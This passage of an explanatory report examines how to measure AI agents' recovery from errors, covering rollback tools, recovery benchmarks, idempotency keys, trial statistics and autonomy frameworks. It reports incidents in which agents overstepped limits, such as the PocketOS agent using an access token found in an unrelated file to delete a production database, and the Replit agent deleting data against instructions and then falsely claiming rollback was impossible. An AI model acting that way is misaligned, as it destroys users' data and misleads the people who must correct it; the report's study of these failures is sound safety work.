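That task comes from MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks built by Zhuang and colleagues. Each task has five to twelve requirements. Whenever the agent submits its work, a checking program describes the first requirement the work fails. The run ends when the work meets every requirement, or when five submissions in a row fail the same requirement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since outperformed, completed 62.2% of the tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the tool to see which ones mattered.

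| What the tool does | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Restores files and context, keeps the note | 87.8% |
| Restores files only, keeps the note | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, without the note | 51.2% |
| Restores context only, keeps the note | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewind. When the tool restored only the context, the agent went back to an earlier view of files it had since changed, and this mismatch probably explains the low score. Evaluators should therefore check what an agent's rollback function restores before giving any credit for it.

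The size of the gain also depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised completion by 4.4 percentage points, from 78.7% to 83.1%, compared with 25.6 points on MettleBench. Rewinding helps more on MettleBench because many of its tasks involve commands whose effects the same tools can't reverse, such as deleting a column of data.

Zhuang and colleagues then took 50 runs that had become stuck and continued each from two identical copies, once with AgentRewind and once without. Agents rescued 15 of the runs with AgentRewind and four without it, so the probabilities of non-recovery for runs of this kind are 0.70 and 0.92. Like Duan and colleagues' counts, these figures are not recovery credits, because an agent can rescue a run after the harm is done.

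The shop would face two further obstacles. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, such as sending an email, and an agent whose note doesn't mention the email may send it again. In these tests, the cue to rewind also came from the checking program, which repeatedly marked the agent's work as wrong. Without such a program, the agent would have to suspect its own mistake before rewinding.

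Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this weakness with a separate reviewer. A language model examines the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback, and also at intervals that depend on how urgent the last review found the situation:

steps until next review = shortest interval + (1 − urgency) × (longest interval − shortest interval)

With intervals between 5 and 25 steps, an urgency of 0.8 leads to a review after 9 steps and an urgency of 0.1 to one after 23. The agent can only request a rollback, and the reviewer decides whether to grant it. Yu and colleagues report that the whole system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. Scheduled reviews can catch errors the agent has overlooked. However, the reviewer reads the agent's own history of the run, so it may accept the agent's mistaken account, as one of Anthropic's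 monitors would have done in the Mythos 5 incident.

### What an undo program can express

A rollback tool can restore only the kinds of state its designers gave it commands for. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit in agents that change their own harness, the software that connects a model to its prompts, tools and settings. Each change comes with a program that saves information beforehand, a program that undoes the change, and a list of the parts of the system the change affects.

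Suppose the agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The system then stores only the new value, so the undo program needs a saved copy of the old one. It also needs a record of whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting. A fixed instruction to "set the limit to 30" would restore the wrong value on a machine where the limit had been 45.

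Other changes need more than one saved value. Requests to an agent may pass through a chain of filters, and if the agent inserts a new filter at the front, the undo program needs a record of the old order. If the agent opens a network connection, the connection gets an identifier that didn't exist before, so a copy made in advance can't contain it. EvoUndo handles this by having the change produce a receipt with the new identifier.

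Sah and colleagues wrote two sets of commands for undo programs. The basic set can restore settings, prompts, the list of tools and the rules for routing requests. The extended set can also restore filters, files, network connections and programs that wait for events, and it can combine several undo steps in the right order. An agent limited to the basic set can't restore an overwritten file however well it understands the problem, and most of the failed undo programs in their tests needed the extended set. Neither set has a command for refunding a customer or recalling an email.

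EvoUndo also tests whether an undo program works, whereas Kang and colleagues' scores relied on the confidence of the person who wrote the rule. EvoUndo first compares the system before and after the change, and rejects the change if it affected anything missing from the list. It then saves the state, makes the change, undoes it and compares the result with the saved state, repeating this from many starting states, some deliberately unusual. It accepts the change only if the undo works in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two sets held back for the final test. It can still miss temporary effects that vanish before the comparison, and effects on anything the test system doesn't represent.

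The shop could test its own undo functions in the same way. An undo for address changes should work in the simple case the programmer had in mind, and also for customers with no previous address, with two addresses, or with an order already on its way.

### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

Publicised incidents can't provide a recovery rate, because an agent that deletes a file and restores it a second later doesn't make the news, and nobody knows how many deletions there were in total. Reports of these incidents can still show where a recovery came from and what nearly prevented it.

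In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted business owner Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it not to touch anything. According to Vanlightly, who retells Lemkin's public posts, the agent then said that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. The agent had access to the live database, but a restorable version survived. Vanlightly doesn't say what first alerted Lemkin or how long the rollback took.

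Recovery depended on the platform's rollback function and Lemkin's decision to use it, so the agent deserves no credit. Its advice could have turned a recoverable error into a permanent loss. If 30% of users believed such advice and gave up, the probability of non-recovery would be 0.3 even if rollback always worked. An evaluator should therefore test what the agent tells people after an error, and the shop should give its staff recovery instructions that don't come from the agent.

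### PocketOS: backups within the agent's reach

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, which hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

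The agent received no warning before the deletion, because Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, did not require confirmation. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited authority. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one made it easy to end up with the broadest kind. By either account, the agent had more authority than PocketOS intended.

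Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the command deleted them along with the database, because Railway kept both in the same volume, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway's documentation, *Backups*, supports this by warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the command made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Customers don't have to set these up, and the agent's command did not destroy them.

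Railway's chief executive told ABC News that staff restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). However, the deletion happened on Friday afternoon, and Crane still had no answer more than 30 hours later. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

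In the meantime, rental firms spent Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see, while Crane helped them reconstruct records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's staff later restored the data from their copy, which counts as a recovery if the harm is permanent data loss. If the harm is a day without bookings, the restore came too late and the multiplier is 1. An evaluator who recorded "restore time: 30 minutes" would miss nearly all of the delay, which came before the restore started.

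Railway's dashboard already let customers cancel a deletion within 48 hours, but the API deleted data immediately. Someone who had tested the undo function in the dashboard would have credited a protection that did not apply to the API, which the agent used. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions. AgentRewind would not have helped, because it can't reverse a call to an outside service.

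### Claude Opus 5: damage from an attempted undo

In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* bases its account on a single Reddit post by the developer. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong folder and ran a command to delete that folder with everything in it. The folder was the developer's profile, which the agent had apparently mistaken for a temporary backup because the path was in an unexpected format. The developer wrote that the command wiped the "entire drive", while Tom's Hardware describes the loss of the profile folder.

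The agent noticed the misplaced backup and caused the damage by trying to correct the error. It then replied "Sorry, typo", so it also recognised the deletion, but too late to help. Its permissions covered every file in the profile, including any copies there. The developer's published remarks do not mention a restore.

Suppose the shop's agent tries to correct 90 of its 100 daily errors, and 2% of those attempts damage something else. An evaluator who counts attempts at correction as recoveries would credit the agent with 90 recoveries. But the attempts add 1.8 new errors a day, some of which may be far worse than the original ones, and the evaluator should count those too. A safer design would have the agent move anything it thinks is a mistake to a holding folder, so that a person could still get it back.

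Vanlightly describes a related failure by Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. The agent tried and failed to create a folder, but carried on as if the folder existed, and destroyed the user's files one by one by trying to move them into it. When the user asked it to reverse the moves, it searched for the files in the missing folder. Vanlightly argues that the failures of reasoning that cause the damage also impair the repair. In HRA terms, this is dependence between an error and its recovery, and it is a reason to keep the means of recovery outside the agent.

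### A television series without a working backup

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). According to Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the deletion destroyed many hundreds of days' work, and the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but did not know of any AI involvement.

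TV4 later said its investigation had found that a human error deleted the series and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* includes both versions. The case may therefore not belong in a list of agent errors, but the backup failed regardless of who or what gave the command.

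None of these reports explains what revealed the deletion, who noticed it, or whether the person or agent responsible also had access to the backup. Nobody restored the edit. The surviving raw footage limited the loss because the producers could cut the series again, but TV4 still moved the premiere from 22 November into 2027, a delay of at least 40 days.

### When a backup earns credit

An evaluator should credit a backup only if the agent can't delete or overwrite it with any credentials it was given or might find. PocketOS, for example, never gave its agent the token for this task. The shop can check by searching the agent's machine for tokens and trying each one against the backup in a test copy of the system. It should also check whether the agent could shorten how long the shop keeps old copies, which would also delete them, though more slowly.

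A single error can destroy copies kept in two places. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) explains that copies in other regions did not stop the deletion, and that a backup with another company saved the data. The regional copies protected against a failed data centre, but one administrative error could delete them all. Similarly, a second copy in the shop's own cloud account offers little protection from an agent that can administer the account.

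A well-separated backup is still useless if nobody knows how to restore it. Futurism describes a case in which Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop computers, deleted a man's family photos. He got them back only after he called Apple's support line and someone there told him that its online storage could be restored to an earlier backup.

The shop should therefore practise the whole restore and time it from the error until staff can work again, including the time to find someone with the authority to act. According to Railway's instructions, for example, the button that starts a restore takes seconds to minutes, but someone then has to review the change and deploy it. The backup can be restored only into the same project and environment, so the shop should also test what happens if the agent has deleted those. Railway keeps the previous volume, so staff can go back to it if someone picks the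 wrong backup.

The shop also has to decide how much data loss it can accept. If it takes 400 orders a day and notices an error at once, restoring the latest of Railway's daily backups loses about 200 orders on average and up to 400. The loss is much larger if the shop notices the error late. Railway keeps daily copies for six days and weekly copies for 27 days, so after ten days the shop needs a weekly copy, which may be up to seven days older than the error. Restoring everything from that copy would discard up to 17 days of changes, or 6,800 orders. A transaction log could save most of them if it is as well protected as the backup.

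The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose someone notices a damaging deletion in time in 90% of cases, a usable copy has survived in 95% of those, and staff finish the restore before the harm begins in 90% of the remainder. The chance of recovery is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.77, so the non-recovery probability is about 0.23. If staff are away at weekends and finish only 20% of restores in time, the non-recovery probability rises to about 0.83 on those days, even though the agent and the backup are the same.

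## How to measure whether an agent recovers

The shop assumed the probabilities in that last calculation. It can measure them instead, but first it has to work out which corrections a test result already includes.

### Corrections that a score already includes

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, score an agent only on the final state, so the failure rate already reflects any mistakes the agent corrected. Suppose the shop gives its agent 1,000 test orders and then checks whether each customer record is right. The agent makes a mistake on 250 orders, corrects 150 of them and leaves 100 wrong, so it scores 90%, a failure rate of 10%. If an evaluator reads in the logs that the agent corrects 60% of its mistakes and multiplies 0.10 by 0.4 to get a failure rate of 4%, the evaluator counts the same 150 corrections twice.

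The evaluator can correctly get the 10% figure either from the final state or by multiplying the error rate before correction by the probability of non-recovery, which gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

Successful runs often contain corrected mistakes. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which covers agents that control robots directly, 62% of the successful runs on one set of tasks included at least one failed action, and 83% did on another. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* describes about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs of coding agents. Passing runs averaged 2.09 errors, not many fewer than the 2.71 in failing runs.

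Agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in the passed runs, but that doesn't mean their non-recovery probability is 0.05. The passed runs leave out most serious uncorrected errors, because a run with one would usually have failed.

Human reliability analysts face the same problem. In the method Xing and colleagues describe, one type of failure is an operator forgetting to start an action the crew has decided on. The base probability for this failure already allows for the operator remembering in time or a colleague noticing. Analysts may add credit only for something else, such as an alarm or a technical advisor watching the plant.

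The shop can likewise start from the 10% and add credit for a supervisor who took no part in the test. It should measure the supervisor's miss rate on the 100 errors the agent left uncorrected, because these may be harder to spot than the 150 it corrected.

A final-state score can also include corrections that came too late, as Duan and colleagues' counts can.

### The same task with and without a fault

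An agent can fail a test of recovery because it recovers badly or because it could never do the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running each task twice. Both runs use the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but the researchers add a fault to only one of them. Their main measure is:

conditional recovery success rate = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the run without a fault succeeds

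Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 pairs. The agent succeeds without the fault in 80 pairs, and in 40 of those it also succeeds with the fault. Its conditional recovery rate is 40/80, or 50%. The other 20 pairs don't count, because the agent failed even without the fault.

The main study used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and changing the structure of a database. Sah and colleagues tested each task with every combination of two models, two software frameworks for running them, three ways of handling faults and 20 seeds, which makes 2,880 pairs. The fault was always a lost reply, meaning that an outside service carried out the agent's request but the agent never received the confirmation.

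The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the runs without a fault, and they recovered in 46.72% of the pairs where that run succeeded. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all faulted runs that succeeded, about 39%. The other 61% failed, about 16 percentage points because the agents couldn't do the task even without a fault and 45 because they didn't recover.

The choice of framework made almost no difference. Naive retry, which simply sends the request again, duplicated an effect, such as a payment, in 53.33% of trials.

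### A payment whose confirmation gets lost

In one example from the paper, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200 dollars:

1. The agent asks the payment service to charge the customer.
2. The service charges the card.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent.
4. The agent sees only that its request timed out, which would also happen if the request had never arrived.
5. The agent sends the request again, and the service charges another 1,200 dollars.

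On the subscription task, naive retry led to duplicates in 60% of trials.

The usual remedy is a unique request key, also called an idempotency key. The agent's software attaches a key to the payment request and reuses it if it resends the request. When the service first processes the request, it stores the key with the result. When the second request arrives, the service finds the key and returns the stored result without charging the card again.

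If the service doesn't look up the key, it treats the second request as a new payment and charges the customer again.

Both payment services in the study honoured idempotency keys. With keys, the agents recovered in every trial of the subscription and wire transfer tasks, compared with 40% and 65% of trials with naive retry. Across all 12 tasks, however, keys raised the recovery rate only from 42.77% to 53.49%, and the agents still duplicated effects in 45.42% of trials.

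The reason is that only three of the 12 services tracked keys. Three others had another form of protection, such as a database that rejected duplicate changes. The remaining six had none, and the agents duplicated the effect in all 400 trials on five of them.

Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services honour keys and tested two newer commercial models. The models produced no duplicates and had a recovery rate of 97.24%, compared with 33.20% when only some services honoured keys. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had used any tool.

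An evaluator should decide separately for each service whether to credit the use of request keys. For example, a shop can send the same request twice with the same key to a test account and check whether the money moves once or twice.

The evaluation should also test for the opposite mistake, in which the service takes a new request for a repeat. In this study, the software calculated each key from the task and the details of the request, so two identical requests within a task got the same key. If the shop owes a customer two separate refunds of 50 dollars, the service might pay only the first. Including a different item number in each request would prevent that.

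### Newer models and the timing of the fault

The two models in the main study, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small and old. The commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better at recovering from lost replies.

| Models | Success without a fault | Recovery with naive retry | Trials with duplicates, naive retry | Recovery with keys on some services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models | 83.54% | 42.77% | 53.33% | 53.49% |
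| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.69% | 21.08% | 65.62% | 33.33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.71% | 21.89% | 51.25% | 33.07% |

The newer models may have been worse, but 12 tasks are too few to tell. For Gemini with naive retry, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from 2.73% to 43.87%.

The timing of the fault mattered much more. On four tasks, the researchers could place the fault before the service changed anything, partway through the change, or after it. The next table gives the commercial models' recovery rates. It includes a fourth method, in which the agent's software checks whether the change has already happened before retrying.

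| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Request keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local log of requests | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If a fault occurs before a request has any effect, the agent can safely try again. A fault partway through leaves the job half done, and repeating the whole request doesn't fix it. Checking the state first helped with only one such task, a software deployment, where the check showed that the new version was already in place and the agent could go on to the next step. On another task, a leftover lock file stopped Git, and checking the state didn't remove it.

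In 3,028 trials with early faults, agents that could do the task never duplicated an effect under any of the four methods. A team that tested only early faults would therefore conclude that naive retry is safe.

The results for checking first also need care, because the researchers added this method after the planned study. In one set of trials with lost replies, it recovered every time on all 11 tasks that the agents could do. But on seven of those tasks, the software couldn't check whether the change had gone through, so it didn't try again. That was the right choice in this test because the change had always gone through. In real use, some requests never arrive, and an agent that never tried again would leave those customers unpaid. A fair test should include both lost replies and lost requests, without telling the agent which one it faces.

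These rates come from faults that the researchers introduced from outside, one per run, in simulated services, so they don't show how likely an agent is to fail to recover from its own mistakes. Those mistakes can be harder to notice. A lost reply produces an error message, but an agent that misreads the refund policy gets a normal confirmation for the wrong refund.

The shop can still use the results to estimate the risk from outside faults, if it knows how often they occur. Suppose it makes 2,000 payments a day and loses the confirmation for one in every thousand. If naive retry duplicates 60% of those payments, the shop will make about 1.2 duplicate payments a day.

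### Starting from a real mistake

A tester can measure whether an agent recovers from its own errors by recording it at work, finding its first mistake, restoring everything to the moment just after that mistake, and letting the agent continue.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early test that comes close to measuring whether an agent recovers. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempted tasks in a computer terminal, and stronger models then took over from the states in which it had failed. They completed 11.2% of these tasks, compared with an average of 26.3% on the original benchmark with a clean start. Part of that gap may arise because the tasks the weak model failed are probably harder than average. The stronger models were also repairing another model's mistakes rather than their own. They did worst when Letta showed them the full history of the failed attempt, and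 better when they saw only the files it had left behind.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) includes agents' own mistakes. Human experts reviewed recordings of six agents operating Android phones and marked the first error in each run. For 65 of the errors, the researchers could return a phone to its state just after the error by repeating the recorded actions exactly. They then let an agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong, and the earlier steps appeared in its context as its own. An attempt counted as a recovery only if the agent completed the whole task.

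| Agent | Its own errors tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 17 | 9 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 10 | 3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9 | 3 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9 | 0 |

Together, the agents recovered from 16 of their 65 errors, which suggests a non-recovery probability of about 0.75. But some of these agents would have failed the task even without the error, so this estimate may be too high.

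Lim and colleagues also restarted agents one step before the error, which lets us check how much the error mattered. Across the 65 cases, GUI-Owl-32B completed 35% of tasks from just before the error and 22% from just after it. The newer Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 52% and 51%, so the error made little difference and most of the model's failures probably had other causes. An evaluator who wants to know how much an error affects completion should run the agent from both starting points, just as *UndoBench* pairs runs with and without a fault.

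The agents also took over after each other's errors. Mobile-Agent-v3-32B recovered from 14 of the 17 errors made by Gemini Flash 3.0, while Gemini recovered from nine of them. This is some evidence for having a different agent make the repair, although Mobile-Agent may just have been better at these tasks.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of the full set of 80 cases on its own, and in 67.5% when run in MobileRun, a framework that makes the model reassess the situation and plan again. The full set includes 15 cases that the researchers had to restore from saved copies. The shop should therefore test the complete system it plans to use.

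### Noticing, repairing and making things worse

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents noticed an error separately from whether they recovered from it. They built 1,216 test cases from errors that 12 agents had made on desktop computers, and let other agents take over at different points after the error. A language model read each agent's first thought after the takeover and judged whether the agent had recognised the error.

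| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed the task from one step after the error | From five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |

Jedi-7B is a model that finds the right place on the screen to click. Adding it to GPT-5.1 hardly changed how often the agent noticed an error, but more than doubled how often the agent completed the task. An evaluator who measured only noticing would have rated the two systems about equal. With Jedi-7B, the agent's task completion rate was higher than the rate at which it noticed errors, perhaps because it noticed some errors only after its first thought.

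All three agents did worse when they took over later, in line with Anthropic's finding that reminders worked less well after a few more turns.

Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. Agents completed the task in 43.1% of cases where the first agent had clicked the wrong button or menu item, but in only 12.7% where it had worked on the wrong file, column or slide. Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern on phones. An agent can often just repeat a failed step if its plan is right, but it has to realise that a plan is wrong before it can correct it. These results support the split between slips and misunderstandings in EPRI's table, which until now rested only on an analogy with nuclear crews.

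Some recovery attempts make things worse. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could return a computer to an earlier state. The researchers stopped a successful run partway and let a model push it off course. The agent then had a few steps to get back. Afterward, the researchers compared the screen with the original and replayed the rest of the successful run. If the replay no longer completed the task, something was still wrong, even if the screen looked right. The shop could use the same method to find a hidden setting that an agent had failed to restore.

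Agents rarely returned to an earlier state on their own. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained to operate computers, did so in under 1% of cases. When the researchers told agents to restore a particular earlier state, the success rate rose by an average of about 18 percentage points.

Bang and colleagues then added these instructed recoveries to full tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from completing 70.3% of tasks to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, differences this small could be chance. But the recordings show how a failed repair can mislead an agent. In one, the agent believed it had restored a font menu it needed and scrolled as if the menu were still open, although a terminal window was in the way.

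### What to record for each error

To find the agent's errors, a clerk could check a random sample of 10,000 actions against the original orders and the refund policy, including actions that the agent later corrected. The shop can't rely on the agent's log for this, because the log shows only the errors that the agent noticed. Suppose the clerk finds 100 errors.

| What to record | How to establish it | Errors |
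|---|---|---|
| Made | The action was wrong when the agent took it | 100 |
| Noticed | The agent's log or behaviour shows that it treated the action as wrong | 70 |
| Reported | The agent told someone who could act on it | 60 |
| Corrected in time | The error was gone before the harm began | 50 |
| Made worse | The attempted correction caused new damage | 2 |

The agent also corrected nine errors too late. Its non-recovery probability is 50/100, or 0.5. An evaluator who counted every noticed error as a recovery would get 0.3. One who looked only at the final state would get 0.41, because the nine late corrections would count as recoveries.

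To tell timely corrections from late ones, the clerk needs to know when the agent made each error, when it noticed the error, when it corrected it, and when the harm began or would have begun.

Reporting an error gives other people a chance to help. In this example, the agent noticed ten errors that it never reported, so if it failed to correct any of them, someone else would have to find them. The clerk should also check whether the reports are true, because an agent can be wrong about a correction, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

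The clerk should also check whether the agent mistakes correct actions for errors and "corrects" them. If it does this to 0.5% of its 9,900 correct actions, it creates about 50 new errors, which cancel out the 50 it corrected in time. A test containing only errors would not reveal this, and an agent that changed everything it looked at could score well on it.

People can disagree about what counts as a recovery. When a second reader went through 24 failed actions for *AgentRoboCritic*, the two readers agreed on 21. The shop should have a second clerk label some of the errors independently and settle the disagreements before calculating a rate.

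### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent recovers in all 300 trials of a test. Its true failure probability, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore can't rule out a failure probability of about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

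| Trials with no failures | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The meaning of the 1% bound depends on what the shop counts as a trial. If each trial is an ordinary action, and the agent leaves no uncorrected error in 300 of them, up to 1% of all its actions could still end in one. At 10,000 actions a day, that is up to 100 uncorrected errors a day. If each trial starts from an error, the bound applies to the non-recovery probability. With 100 errors a day, a non-recovery probability of 1% would leave about one uncorrected. The second test is much more informative but takes more work, because an agent that errs in 1% of its actions has to take about 30,000 actions to produce 300 errors, and someone has to find them.

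Small tests give only a rough estimate of an agent's recovery rate. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered from nine of its 17 errors, or 53%, but its true recovery rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeating the same few tasks breaks that assumption. In the main *UndoBench* study, naive retry recovered either every time or never on eight of the 11 tasks that the agents could do. Running 12 tasks 25 times each gives 300 trials, but if nearly every repeat has the same result, the test is closer to 12 independent trials than to 300. With no failures in 12 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that extra seeds make the result for each task more precise but don't add any tasks.

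Lim and colleagues measured a milder form of the problem. In one of their analyses, 18 agents attempted each case, and their results were similar enough that the trials provided only 39% as much information as the same number of independent trials. If the same were true of the shop's 300 trials, they would provide as much information as about 117 independent trials, and the bound would be about 2.5%.

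The shop also needs enough trials for each kind of error. Suppose 270 of its 300 trials start from a wrong address and 30 from a wrong refund, and the agent recovers every time. The bound for wrong addresses is about 1.1%, but for wrong refunds it is still 9.5%.

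## Turning recovery evidence into an autonomy level

The upper bound is 1.1% for wrong addresses and 9.5% for wrong refunds, so the shop has better grounds for letting its agent change addresses on its own than for letting it pay refunds on its own. Neither figure determines how much freedom the agent should have. Several published frameworks include reversibility in that decision, but mostly as a label, without measuring how often recovery works.

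### How current frameworks use reversibility

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over |
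| 3 | Consultant | Gives the agent feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and resolves blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The essay treats the autonomy level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can work at level 1. It doesn't use reversibility to choose a level, and it doesn't explain how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

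Reversibility has a larger role in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by the nonprofit Partnership on AI and written by contributors from companies, universities and civil society. The report uses three factors to decide how much automated monitoring an agent needs: the stakes, the reversibility of its actions, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. It lists payments, messages and data deletion as irreversible. Those labels are cautious, since deleted data can be restored from a protected backup, as in the Replit case.

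Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for companies in January 2026 and expanded it in May. The framework treats reversibility as one factor in how bad an error would be. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, for example, but can't take back an email to an outsider. The framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions.

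It also describes how the company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of the requests alone, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. According to the framework, errors in the automated group cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That may be too optimistic for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a salary file, a reviewer who finds the mistake in a biweekly audit can withdraw the access, but the person may already have read the file.

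OpenAI's early agents used a simpler rule. The company released Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser, in January 2025 and replaced the underlying model in May. In a safety document for the new model, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to have the agent ask for confirmation before any action that affects the state of the world, such as a purchase or an email. It also trained the agent to refuse banking transactions and required users to watch it work on sensitive sites. The confirmation rule covers reversible actions, such as a purchase the user could cancel, as well as irreversible ones, such as an email that nobody can recall.

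No numerical recovery credit appears in the essay, Singapore's framework, OpenAI's document or the summary of Partnership on AI's report. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) does propose a numerical limit, an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and once the running total reaches the budget, the agent must stop until a person authorises it again. This limits how much irreversible damage an agent can do between two human decisions, but it doesn't estimate how many errors anyone would correct.

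The existing rule closest to a recovery credit is a yes-or-no test in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Ghanem sets the highest autonomy level allowed for each type of action in software security using five criteria: consequence, reversibility, urgency, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. An agent may disconnect a live server without individual approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to a named person who is accountable for the results.

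Other frameworks also grant autonomy by type of action. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mines in which agents automatically take only reversible actions that people have authorised in advance. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that could technically do more but only makes recommendations, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The reversible parts of that agent's work may become more autonomous first.

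### A day of 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and errs on 1% of the actions in each class. Harm is in arbitrary units. For compensable errors, it is the harm that remains after compensation, such as a customer's lost time.

| Class | Actions | Errors | Harm per unrecovered error | Harm with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 9,000 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Compensable | 900 | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
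| Irreversible | 100 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Without recovery, the expected harm totals 52,700 a day. An evaluator who applies a non-recovery probability of 0.1 to everything gets 5,270 a day.

Now suppose the evaluator uses a separate multiplier for each class. It is 0.1 for restorable errors. It is 0.5 for compensable errors, because someone cancels half of them before they do any harm, for example by stopping a payment that hasn't settled. It is 1 for irreversible errors:

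(90 × 0.1 × 10) + (9 × 0.5 × 200) + (1 × 1 × 50,000) = 90 + 900 + 50,000 = 50,990

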